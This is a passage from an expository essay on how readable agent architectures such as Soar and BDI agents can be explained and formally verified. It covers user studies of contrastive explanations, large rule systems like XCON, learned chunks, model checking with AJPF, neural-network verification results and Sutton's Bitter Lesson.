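The spatula scenario suggests why people sometimes preferred the longer explanation. The software had compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, so its short explanation didn't mention that the first side was ready. Someone wondering why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would have wanted to know that. The drone's short explanation left out its low battery for a similar reason. Winikoff therefore recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

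People who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than those who received full ones. Median trust on a five-point scale was 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. The evidence is stronger for the robot (p = 0.009) than for the drone (p = 0.042). Contrastive explanations also increased people's confidence that the system had acted correctly in the first two scenarios. They increased people's sense of understanding in only one of six scenarios, which is weak evidence because six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold have about a 26% chance (1 − 0.95⁶) of producing at least one false positive. Ratings of quality and level of detail didn't differ significantly in any scenario.

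Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In the spatula and charging scenarios, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Median trust was also lower with full explanations, but not significantly, so Winikoff goes further than his results when he concludes that full explanations reduced trust.

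He suspects that the full explanations were too long or complex. He also cites Kaptein and colleagues (2019), who found that explanations from a health-support system for children with diabetes made participants less likely to follow its recommendations. They suggested that telling people what they already know may put them off. The full explanation about the spatula fits this idea, since it lists both cooking pancakes and making pancakes as the robot's goals.

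Lower confidence in the drone might also be a sensible response to what the explanations revealed. Before leaving to recharge, the drone had agreed to guide a rescuer. Its explanation mentioned that it had received no new requests, so a careful reader could wonder what had happened to the earlier one. In both supply scenarios, the full explanation cited a task of guiding the rescuer, although the drone's task was to deliver supplies.

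People who trusted technology more in general also tended to trust the robot (ρ = 0.52) and the drone (ρ = 0.38) more. The correlation with trust in the phone assistant was similar (ρ = 0.46). These correlations are moderate, so explanations could still affect trust.

### Predicting behaviour and catching errors

An explanation can appeal to a person, increase their trust in the system, help them predict what it will do next or help them notice its mistakes. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A user might like the travel assistant's explanation that it avoids Doncaster because of track works, trust the assistant and correctly predict that it will avoid Doncaster again, without realising that the works ended two years ago.

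| Study | What participants did | What this measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harbers and colleagues | Chose the most useful explanations | Liking |
| Broekens and colleagues | Rated naturalness and usefulness | Liking |
| Kaptein and colleagues (2017) | Chose between goals and beliefs | Liking |
| Winikoff and colleagues | Ranked explanations of a coffee errand | Liking |
| Winikoff and Sidorenko | Ranked explanations and rated their trust in the assistant | Liking and trust |
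| Winikoff | Compared explanations, rated trust and judged whether actions were correct | Liking, trust and confidence in particular actions |

None of these results comes from asking people to predict an agent's next action or find a fault in it. Winikoff asked participants whether they understood how the system had made its decision, but people can be wrong about that. He took the question from a 2020 paper by Buçinca and colleagues, whose title includes the warning that "proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading". His robot and drone were also meant to be trustworthy, so higher trust counted as a success. If the drone had flown away from a rescuer by mistake, an explanation that raised trust would have been harmful.

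Research on driving comes closer to testing performance. Winikoff summarises an experiment by Omeiza and colleagues (2021) in which people received explanations of an autonomous vehicle's behaviour. Contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve people's understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but they made people better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. An investigator might care more about this improvement than about how satisfying the explanation was.

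Studies of machine-learning models have directly tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output and catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. People saw either the model's full workings or only its output. Across experiments with 3,800 participants, those who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when doing so would have helped them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

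This result seriously weakens the claim that a readable architecture makes errors easy to spot. The model's workings were correct, visible and much simpler than a Soar program, yet showing them still distracted people from an implausible price. An engineer with time to study a trace may do better than someone making a series of quick estimates, but the experiment is not evidence of that.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) found that explanations do help under some conditions. Participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard, they accepted fewer wrong answers if they also received an explanation that made the answer easier to check. This suggests that beliefs may be more useful for catching errors than their modest effect on people's preferences implies. A user can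 check a robot's belief that there is no beer by looking in the fridge, but has no similar way to check that the robot preferred to order online.

Clancey proposed a more demanding test in 1993, when he described how he would have introduced MYCIN to medical students if he could start again. He would have shown them cases the program handled well, then challenged them to find patients in the clinic for whom it failed and to explain why. Researchers could give two groups the same task with a BDI agent, show only one group the agent's explanations, and count the faults each group found.

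## Does an architecture stay readable as it grows, learns and perceives?

The traces in earlier sections were short because the tasks were small: two jugs of water, a cup of coffee, a choice between three journeys. An agent that does useful work may need thousands of rules. It may write many of them itself, and it may rely on a trained network to identify what is in front of it.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguishes two meanings of transparency in a model. A model is decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. It is simulatable if a person can take an input and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A Soar rule about jugs is easy to explain, but nobody could work through five thousand such rules. Lipton concludes that rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable,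 and that an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) also argues that no one could calculate a decision in their head from a very large number of simple rules. Researchers often keep such models small so that people can follow them. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason.

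Lipton adds that the size of a model and the work behind one answer can grow at very different rates. A full decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions contains 1,023 questions, but any single decision uses only ten. A decision in a large rule system likewise uses only a small part of the system, so a person may be able to check that decision even if she could never follow the system as a whole.

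### Rule systems at working size

The best-documented case is R1, later called XCON, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to work out how the parts of each customer's order, typically about 90, fitted together. The version delivered to DEC in 1980 had about 750 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that it grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC found it increasingly hard to change. Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the system's most serious drawback.

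An engineer could read any one of those rules. But large rule-based systems usually don't specify well what function each rule performs, as Yen, Juang and MacGregor explain in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*. A rule might state a fact about cabinets, or it might be there only to make another rule fire first. An engineer who changes a rule needs to know which other rules depend on it. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs that could interact, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million, though most of these pairs don't interact. DEC eventually designed a new rule language, RIME, and began rewriting XCON in it to make maintenance easier.

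Lipton describes a similar problem in simple statistical models. In a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age. The weight is easy to read, but a person who looks only at that weight could draw the wrong conclusion.

TacAir-Soar, the simulated pilot that Debrief explained, was about as large. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* describes a system that could fly most of the US military's fixed-wing missions. By the late 1990s it had more than 5,000 rules, which its builders organised into about 450 operators.

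Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, in *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, describe how TacAir-Soar's developers checked the program. They linked its rules to the doctrine, documents and expert interviews behind them, which gave readers the kind of justification that MYCIN's rules lacked. They also let people inspect the agent's decisions during a run and had experts judge its behaviour. In a 1998 exercise, the program flew more than 200 sorties in five days. Afterwards, the experts wanted to understand what went into its decisions better than they could by inspecting its inputs, so the developers built them a graphic display of how the simulated pilot represented its situation and the resulting decision.

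So experts needed another layer of software to make sense of a symbolic system, even with access to its inputs. They also found some faults only by watching, such as jerky flight corrections that were visible in the detailed graphics of the human pilots' simulators but that a more casual observer would have missed. Nielsen was president of the company that supplied TacAir-Soar. He and his colleagues give no figures on how long it took to trace a fault.

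Both systems were large but narrow. *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018) points out that Soar agents have no general knowledge, and treats this as a problem of size. Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984, is the exception. It holds tens of millions of hand-written and derived assertions about everyday life in a logic-based language. Its builders divide these into contexts, so that "there are no vampires" can hold in the ordinary world without contradicting its assertions about *Dracula*. An engineer can read any assertion, and Cyc can list the ones that support an answer, but no one could read them all.

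In a story from the early years of the project, Cyc asked whether a man called Fred was still a person while he was shaving. It had been told that people have no electrical parts, and Fred was using an electric razor. A reviewer checking the assertions one at a time would have passed them all, because each looked sensible by itself, but once the question appeared, its source was easy to find. Roughly speaking, when a system is decomposable but not simulatable, people can explain its surprising behavior well but are much less able to anticipate it.

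However, a system can remain maintainable as it grows. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) draws on several years of activity logs from a company that sells a method called Ripple-Down Rules. When such a system gives a wrong answer, an expert adds an exception to the rule responsible, and the exception can apply only where that rule would have applied. The logs show experts still adding knowledge after years of use. To do so, they need to understand only the case in front of them and the rule that went wrong, not the thousands of other rules. The logs can't show whether anyone understood the whole system.

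### Rules that the agent writes for itself

An agent that learns can outgrow its programmers' understanding without anyone typing a rule. Chunking, which turns the result of a solved impasse into a new Soar rule, uses the same format as hand-written rules. The chunk from the jug puzzle would look something like this hand-made version:

```
chunk-27
  if    state S1 has goal G1, jugs J1 and J2,
        and proposed operators O1 and O2
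        G1 wants 1 gallon in J1
        J1 holds 3 and contains 0
        J2 holds 5 and contains 0
        O1 fills J1
        O2 fills J2
  then  O1 is better than O2
```

A patient reader can follow this learned rule, or chunk, but it has a serial number instead of a descriptive name, and no comment. Other goals and starting positions would produce similar chunks that differ in a line or two. In 1993 Robert Doorenbos reported on whether a computer could still match rules quickly after a Soar program had learned more than 100,000 of them. A person who spent one minute on each rule would need about 42 working weeks to read them all.

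The two main architectures, ACT-R and Soar, create this problem at different speeds. According to *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, ACT-R combines pairs of rules that fire one after the other, and has to learn a new rule several times before using it. A Soar chunk can compress any number of rule firings and takes effect after one episode. Soar therefore learns faster, but each chunk may leave more reasoning out of later traces, and a bad chunk can affect behaviour immediately.

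Soar's learning procedure is easy to inspect. In an example from Kim and Rosenbloom (1996), four rules fire while Soar solves a problem, and Soar builds a new rule from the three that contribute to the result. Lipton uses the term "algorithmic transparency" for learning methods that people understand in this way, and he says that deep learning lacks it. However, understanding the method doesn't guarantee that it will produce a good rule.

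The best-known failure is the over-general chunk, which leaves out a condition that mattered. Suppose the travel assistant, in a substate, searches the rail company's notices and writes "warning" in the substate if it finds a strike. One of its rules prefers the cheaper train if there is no warning. On a normal day it finds no strike, picks the cheaper train and learns a chunk. The chunk can test only facts in the original state, and the missing warning wasn't one of them, so the learned rule is just "if two trains meet the deadline, prefer the cheaper one". On the day of a strike, the chunk settles the choice before any impasse arises, so the assistant doesn't check the notices and books a train that won't run.

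An engineer reading that chunk would see nothing wrong with it, only a reasonable preference for low fares, and a trace from the day of the strike would correctly show that the chunk decided the choice. Soar offers two defences. Programmers can tell it not to learn from reasoning that tested for an absence in the substate, though Soar then learns less. They can also use the "explain" command to see which rule firings produced a chunk, which here would reveal the test for a warning. But Soar keeps the necessary details only if someone switched on recording before it learned the chunk.

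Other learning methods can produce the same kind of error. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed care, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low. An advantage of readable rules is that a doctor who read "asthma lowers the risk" would probably be suspicious. The preference for cheap trains would be harder to catch, because it agrees with common sense.

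### Numbers that settle the choice

A learned number carries even less information about its origin than a chunk does. In ACT-R, each rule's utility, which is used to choose between rules, merges all its past rewards into one figure. Suppose one rule always earns a reward of 7 and another alternates between 0 and 14. At the usual learning rate, the first rule's utility settles at 7 and the second's swings between about 6.2 and 7.8. An engineer who looked only at the utilities could easily think the rules equally good, although one is dependable and the other fails half the time. A log of the rewards would show the difference.

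Activation has the same weakness, and a large memory makes it worse. An engineer can use the histories of ten facts in memory to work out why the model retrieved one of them, but with ten thousand facts she may be able to do little more than print the two highest activation values and see that one was larger.

Ron Sun's architecture CLARION is opaque on purpose. Sun wanted to model skills that people have but can't put into words, so he gave it two levels. The explicit level contains rules that a person can read, and the implicit level contains neural networks. Both can recommend actions, and CLARION has several ways of combining their advice. One is a weighted sum:

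score = v × (explicit score) + w × (implicit score)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 0.4 and w is 0.6. A rule favours turning left, so left gets an explicit score of 1 and right gets 0. The network gives left 0.3 and right 0.9. Left wins by 0.58 to 0.54. If the network's score for left falls to 0.2, right wins by 0.54 to 0.52. The readable rule favours left both times, so it can't explain why the agent turned right in the second case.

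CLARION can also learn from the bottom up. When an action selected by the network succeeds, CLARION may write a rule recommending that action in similar situations. People can read this rule, but at first it only describes what the network already does. Whether the rule later affects behavior depends on how much weight the explicit level has. To test whether it does, an engineer would have to change or remove the rule.

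### Correct reasoning from a wrong label

Perception can mislead a readable agent without adding a single unreadable rule. Consider a household robot that someone has asked to fill the dog's bowl. A vision network identifies the objects in the kitchen, and everything after that is symbolic:

```
1  network   bottle-3: water 0.91, cleaning fluid 0.06, other 0.03
2  belief    bottle-3 contains water
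3  goal      fill the dog's bowl
4  rule      pour only water into a drinking bowl
5  check     bottle-3 contains water: allowed
6  action    pour bottle-3 into the bowl
```

The bottle contains cleaning fluid, so line 2 is false, but lines 3 to 6 contain no errors. If the owner asks how the robot could do such a thing, it can truthfully reply that it has a rule against pouring anything but water. The rule is a good one, but it could protect the dog only if line 2 was true.

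Line 2 also discarded the 6% chance that the network gave to cleaning fluid, because the belief "bottle-3 contains water" doesn't include probabilities. That chance is far too high for something that might poison a pet. A designer could keep the probabilities and have the robot ask a person whenever the chance of a dangerous liquid exceeds 1%. The rule is sensible and anyone could read it, but it relies on the network giving uncertain answers when it is wrong, and a network could give a wrong answer a 99.9% chance. Lipton mentions experiments in which changes too small for a person to notice made vision networks misclassify images.

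The problem grows with the number of things an agent has to recognise. If a decision depends on ten labels, each right 95% of the time with independent errors, all ten will be right in about 60% of cases (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40%, at least one label would be wrong, but the trace would look just as tidy.

Lipton's definition of decomposability covers this case because it requires the inputs, as well as the rules, to be individually understandable. A label such as "water" may not meet that requirement even though an observer understands the English word, because the rule's actual input is the output of a network that may respond to clear plastic and a blue cap.

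### Names that promise too much

The same doubt applies to the names that programmers choose. Drew McDermott (1976), not the John McDermott who built R1, attacked the habit of giving parts of a program names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he says that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise, and may mislead himself more than anyone. McDermott suggests that the researcher call the loop G0034 instead and see whether he can still convince people that it does any understanding.

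This objection applies more to symbolic architectures than to most programs, because so much of their claim to transparency depends on readable words. A program would run identically if "Goal: keep the passenger safe" were replaced with "G0034: P2 X7", but the label would no longer reassure a reader.

An entry would deserve the name "goal" if the agent kept pursuing it after a setback, tried another way when the first failed, rejected options that conflicted with it and stopped once it had been achieved, even by someone else. An engineer can test all of this with the names hidden. Suppose G0034 is linked to a mug being in the cupboard. G0034 is working as a goal if the robot tries the left door when the right one sticks, and stops when it sees that a person has already put the mug away.

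The standard reply to McDermott is that a symbol gets its meaning from what causes the program to create it, what the program infers from it and what actions it leads to. On this view, a symbol named "chandelier" still means "block" if a Soar program uses it for blocks.

The reply is good, but it leaves two difficulties. A robot might have identical rules for tea and coffee, since it fetches both from a shelf and serves both in a cup. The two symbols then have the same role in the rules, and only the connection to the robot's sensors makes one of them mean tea. In a modern robot, that connection is usually a trained network. The rules are the most readable part of the system, but they may get some of their meaning from this network, which is the least readable part.

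The other difficulty is that a symbol's role may be much smaller than its name suggests. A robot might record "path safe" whenever there is no obstacle within a metre. The definition is clear and the symbol affects what the robot does, but someone reading the trace might assume that the robot had also checked for a wet floor. She could look up the rule and find out, but the familiar word gives her no reason to do so.

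Researchers who study trained networks face the same criticism when they label a feature "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues responded by swapping the feature for another and checking whether the model's answer changed. A similar test on a symbolic agent would be better evidence of what a symbol represents than the symbol's name.

### What defenders can still claim

One way to review a large agent is through summaries, so few defenders need to claim that a person could follow all of it. Someone reviewing a TacAir-Soar mission could start with "intercepted an aircraft", open that up to find "used weapons", and read individual rules only where something looks odd. People read large organisations and large programs this way, and it works well if each level accurately describes the one below. But the programmer chooses the names and boundaries of the levels, so a badly named operator can hide a mistake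 from anyone who stops at the summary.

Another is to answer questions as they come up. In a 1998 demonstration that Nielsen and colleagues describe, a human pilot told his TacAir-Soar wingman to turn to a heading of 270. The wingman acknowledged the order, asked him to authenticate himself and kept flying in the same direction. It was following a procedure that required it to verify unfamiliar instructions, though it looked like disobedience or a bug, and it turned as soon as the pilot authenticated correctly. Someone who asks about such an event needs to see only one procedure, so it matters little how many other rules the program has. But she has to notice something worth asking about, and before the strike nobody would have questioned the travel assistant's preference for cheap trains.

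The most defensible claim is an even narrower one, that an engineer can find the component responsible when something goes wrong. With the dog's bowl, she can compare the stored image with line 1, see that the rules worked properly and report the problem to whoever trained the network. The claim also holds for the over-general chunk if Soar recorded how the chunk formed.

It is weaker for faults that arise from a combination of components. Neither the assertion about electrical parts nor the one about Fred's razor was faulty on its own, and a programmer could have fixed the problem by changing either one or adding a third. XCON's maintainers had a similar difficulty. After finding a rule to change, they still had to work out how the change would affect the other 6,199.

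## What can be proved about an agent whose decisions are explicit?

In a program much smaller than XCON, a computer can use model checking to find out whether a changed rule causes trouble elsewhere. Model checking automatically searches every state the program can reach to test whether a stated property always holds. A robot's complete software is far too large for this, because the search would have to cover every camera image and every way a wheel might slip. Advocates of BDI agents see another benefit in keeping decisions separate from perception and control, since the part that makes decisions may be small enough to check exhaustively.

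Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, also narrow the claim they try to prove. Ideally, an engineer would show that nothing bad ever happens, written □¬bad, where □ means "at every moment from now on", but that depends on the weather, the brakes and other drivers. Dennis and colleagues replace it with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes". In practice, they try to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe.

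### From a sentence to a formula

Dennis and colleagues write their agents in Gwendolen, a BDI language similar to AgentSpeak, and check them with a program called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). AJPF's language for properties has operators for time and for an agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. A requirement for a self-driving car might be

□(B collision_ahead → ◇ I avoid_collision)

where ◇ means "now or at some later moment" and I means "the agent intends". In words, whenever the agent believes a collision is coming, it eventually intends to avoid it. AJPF tests each part against the agent's own data. For example, the agent intends to avoid the collision if it has that goal and has selected a plan for achieving it. BDI explanations use the same entries, so an engineer can prove something about an agent's reasons as well as its actions.

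The word "eventually" makes this a weak requirement for a car, because an agent that formed the intention after the crash would satisfy it.

### Supplying every combination of beliefs

One of the programs that Dennis and colleagues checked is a cruise-control agent that tries to reach the speed limit. It contains this rule and plan:

```
can_accelerate :- B safe & ~B driver_accelerates & ~B driver_brakes

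+!at_speed_limit [achieve] : {B can_accelerate}
    <- perf(accelerate), wait;
```

The agent concludes that it can accelerate if it believes the distance to the car in front is safe and has no belief that the driver is using either pedal. Another plan accelerates when the driver does, but only if the agent believes that this is safe. The property to check is

□(A accelerate → B safe)

where A means that the agent has just taken an action. Whenever the agent accelerates, it must believe that it is a safe distance from the car in front. The check has four steps:

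1. The engineer lists the beliefs that can arrive from outside. Separate code turns measurements into beliefs, so she can read the list from that code. Here there are four: the distance is safe, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is accelerating and the driver is braking.
2. She replaces the sensors with a small program that supplies a random selection of these beliefs each time the agent acts. Four beliefs allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations.
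3. AJPF runs the agent. At each random selection it saves the current state, tries one combination, and later returns to try all the others.
4. The search ends when there are no new states to explore or when AJPF finds a run that breaks the property.

The cruise-control plans can call for acceleration under only three of the 16 combinations, and all three include the belief that the distance is safe. If the programmer had left that condition out of the plan for the driver's pedal, AJPF would have found a run in which the driver presses the accelerator while too close to the car in front and the agent accelerates.

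Four of the combinations have the driver accelerating and braking at once. Dennis and colleagues include them because a faulty sensor could report both. Including such combinations takes more computation, because every additional yes-or-no belief then doubles the number of combinations. With 20 beliefs, there would be more than a million after each action.

AJPF searches the runs of the actual program, while most model checking examines a simplified model of a system, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) explains. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024) describes an earlier method for AgentSpeak that translated each program into the input language of a general-purpose checker. A proof about a translation is useful only if the translation matches the program. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that AJPF runs before the robot is in use, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

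### Satellites that repair their own thrusters

A satellite in low Earth orbit can communicate with a ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes on each pass, so it has to handle many faults without help from the ground. Dennis and colleagues built agents that flew satellites in formation and switched a thruster to a spare fuel line if the first one broke. They tested the agents in simulation, where a "gremlin" program caused failures, and on physical models in a laboratory. They then checked the programs with AJPF on a laptop.

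| What AJPF checked | Thruster failures allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if repairs work | One thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, or believes a thruster is broken | Any of three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader never believes it has given one satellite two positions | None | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
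| The leader eventually gets four satellites from a square into a line | None | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

The checks found errors that the earlier tests had missed. For example, a satellite might abandon a manoeuvre and then receive a report that another thruster had broken, or repair a thruster and then receive a report that it was broken again. The programmers added plans for these cases. This is good evidence that exhaustive checking can improve a real program, because the team hadn't written the code with such checks in mind.

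The table also shows that AJPF explored only roughly one to seven states a second. Dennis and colleagues, who call the technology very slow, wanted to include repairs to all three thrusters in the second check, but the search became too large to set up in a reasonable time. One remedy is to convert the agent program into a model for a faster checker, though this loses some of the advantage of checking the program itself.

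### Cars that join a platoon

A platoon is a line of vehicles in which a professional driver leads and the others follow automatically, about five metres apart. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, wrote a Gwendolen agent for each vehicle. They required, among other things, that:

- a vehicle starts changing lane to join only after the leader has agreed
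- automatic steering comes on only when the vehicle is close enough to the one in front, which means less than 20 metres
- a vehicle leaves without the leader's permission only in an emergency

AJPF was too slow to check a whole platoon and couldn't handle time limits, so Kamali and colleagues used it to check one agent at a time, with arbitrary input from the other vehicles. They checked the timing of the whole platoon on a simplified model in another program, Uppaal.

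They could split the work this way because none of their requirements set a deadline for a belief or an intention. A rule that a car must intend to brake within half a second of noticing danger would set such a deadline, and neither half of the method would cover it. Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018), in *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, later added reasoning about the stretch of road each vehicle needs to operate safely.

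### Where the proof stops

AJPF could prove that the household robot pours only what it believes to be water, and the dog would still get cleaning fluid.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and try to state every assumption. In one example, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person trapped under rubble. They used AJPF to prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will find the person, they had to assume further that its sensors detect a person exactly when the robot and the person share a square, that its belief about its own position is correct, and that the person doesn't move.

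The cruise-control proof combines results in a similar way. Other researchers had already proved mathematically that cars don't collide if they keep a certain distance, and AJPF showed that the agent accelerates only when it believes it has that distance. Together, these proofs show that the car is safe if the agent's belief is true, but neither shows that the belief is true.

Designers can check some assumptions while the system is running by using a run-time monitor, a separate program that watches for violations of a stated condition. The second satellite proof assumes that switching fuel lines eventually gets a thruster working, so a monitor could alert the ground if the agent still believed the thruster was broken a minute later. Assumptions about perception are harder to monitor because the monitor also relies on fallible sensors. It can compare a camera with a radar, but if both miss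 an obstacle, it won't detect the error.

Another approach is to divide the verification between modules. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) gives the deciding module a contract that states what the module guarantees, and uses AJPF to check that the agent keeps it. The perception module then needs its own contract, and the evidence for it will usually be a probability, such as the share of obstacles a camera detects. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) translates a BDI agent into a model for a probabilistic checker, which the agent can also query during a run to explore the consequences of its choices.

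Simulation covers other gaps. In *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation*, Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) connected a BDI language to a simulator so that developers can test the same program they will later deploy. AJPF tries every combination of beliefs, including absurd ones, whereas a simulator produces the sequences of events that would occur in a modelled world. The results depend on the model. In their drone example, scheduling the agents' reasoning more coarsely could give misleading results.

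A proof also stops applying when the program changes, for example when a Soar agent learns a new rule by chunking. Dennis and colleagues suggest that future agents could test each new plan against their safety constraints before adopting it.

### What tools can prove about a neural network

Since a trained network often supplies the agent's beliefs, an obvious next step is to prove something about the network. The most common property is local robustness. For an image x₀ with the label c, it requires that

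label(x) = c for every image x in which no pixel value differs from x₀ by more than ε

Because tools can't try every such image, many calculate the range of values that each artificial neuron could produce, layer by layer. In an invented example, the score for "water" must lie between 2.1 and 3.0 and the score for "cleaning fluid" between 0.4 and 1.7. These ranges don't overlap, so no permitted change can swap the labels. If the ranges overlap, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

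Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on how well current tools do this. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. The problems covered networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Parameters | Property |
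|---|---|---|
| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The system is stable within a region |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds for every state within set bounds |
| Collision advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice for given ranges of five inputs |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives small changes to an image |
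| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The properties that cover a wide range of situations are those of small networks with few inputs. For large image networks, each problem covers only images similar to a single picture. The traffic-sign problems used three photographs for each of three networks, so solving them all would give guarantees about nine photographs. Small networks also account for much of the 94%, since almost a third of the problems involved sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

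People who rely on these results must also trust the tools. The organisers counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, compared with one from α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues want to eventually require each tool to produce a proof that others can check.

### Stable labels and true ones

A proof of local robustness doesn't establish the assumption that AJPF leaves unproved. If the household robot's network mistakes a photograph of cleaning fluid for water, a tool might prove that it would make the same mistake for every similar photograph. A proof for a correctly labelled image is more reassuring, but it doesn't apply to the next bottle the robot sees. To prove that the network's labels are true in general, someone would have to define "contains water" in terms of pixels.

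One set of problems in the competition does test whether an agent's belief would be true, but only for pictures that a network can draw. One network draws a road scene with a car at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools check that the estimate, which would become the agent's belief, stays close to the requested distance. The drawn pictures may differ from what a real camera records.

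The collision-advice networks differ in that they receive a few measurements of the aircraft's situation and choose a turn. A proof about them therefore covers what the system decides given its inputs, but not whether those inputs are accurate. AJPF's proofs have the same scope. This kind of guarantee therefore does not strictly require an explicit architecture, as long as the network is small and its inputs have clear meanings. But an engineer can state properties only of the network's inputs and outputs, because the network has no labelled intentions to mention in a formula.

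Large language models are far outside this range. In the competition's sentence problems, a larger language model turned the sentences into vectors, and the proofs covered only the small classifier that took those vectors as input. An engineer could still prove something about the program around a language model by allowing for every possible reply, as AJPF does with sensor readings. For the travel assistant with separate checkers, she might prove that it never books a journey the checkers have rejected, whatever the model outputs. She couldn't prove in this way that the model's conclusion that a heavy suitcase rules out a change of trains was right.

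## What does explicit structure cost in capability?

People can exhaustively check only small agents, and a proof about an agent is of little use if the agent can't do the job. Developers will also be reluctant to adopt a readable design that is much weaker than an unreadable one.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument against built-in structure comes from a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, makes four observations about 70 years of AI research:

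1. Researchers have often tried to build their own knowledge into their agents.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit more computing power.

Sutton attributes this to computing getting steadily cheaper. Researchers tend to design for the computers they have, and when computing power is fixed, adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But much more power becomes available soon after a typical project ends, and methods that rely heavily on human knowledge are often badly suited to using it. Sutton accepts that adding knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, but says that in practice time spent on one is time not spent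 on the other.

His examples are chess, Go, speech and vision. The machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Search succeeded again in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks have replaced early programs that searched for edges and simple shapes.

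Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are too complex to build in, and that researchers should build in only the methods a system needs to discover them. This counts heavily against hand-written knowledge like that in XCON and Cyc, but less clearly against the fixed parts of an architecture. Soar, for example, solves problems by search, one of the two methods Sutton recommends. However, Soar has never had a way to use a thousand times more computing power to gain anything like a thousand times more knowledge.

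### What the history leaves open

The roboticist Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, though he granted that Sutton had many good examples. Those examples also contain a good deal of design. People designed the chess machine's search procedure and special hardware to run it. Go programs kept search and added learning. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. So Sutton's history supports choosing general structure over detailed knowledge, but not removing structure altogether.

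The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a reposting of Sutton's essay with comments, agrees that general methods combined with computing power keep producing the best results. He asks how wide a range of problems suits search and learning, and what people should do about the rest. In chess and Go, a program can play millions of games and find out at once who won. A satellite operator can't break a million thrusters to see which repairs work, although a good simulator would partly make up for this.

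Sutton's contests also measured only performance. Nobody needed the chess machine to justify a move, and a bad move could only lose a game. The managers of a nuclear waste store might sensibly accept a slightly weaker robot if they could check its decisions, and the history of chess provides no evidence against that choice. This reply works only while the difference in performance is small, because a robot that often drives into drums is not the safer choice, even if it is easy to understand.

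### Rudin's claim and its reach

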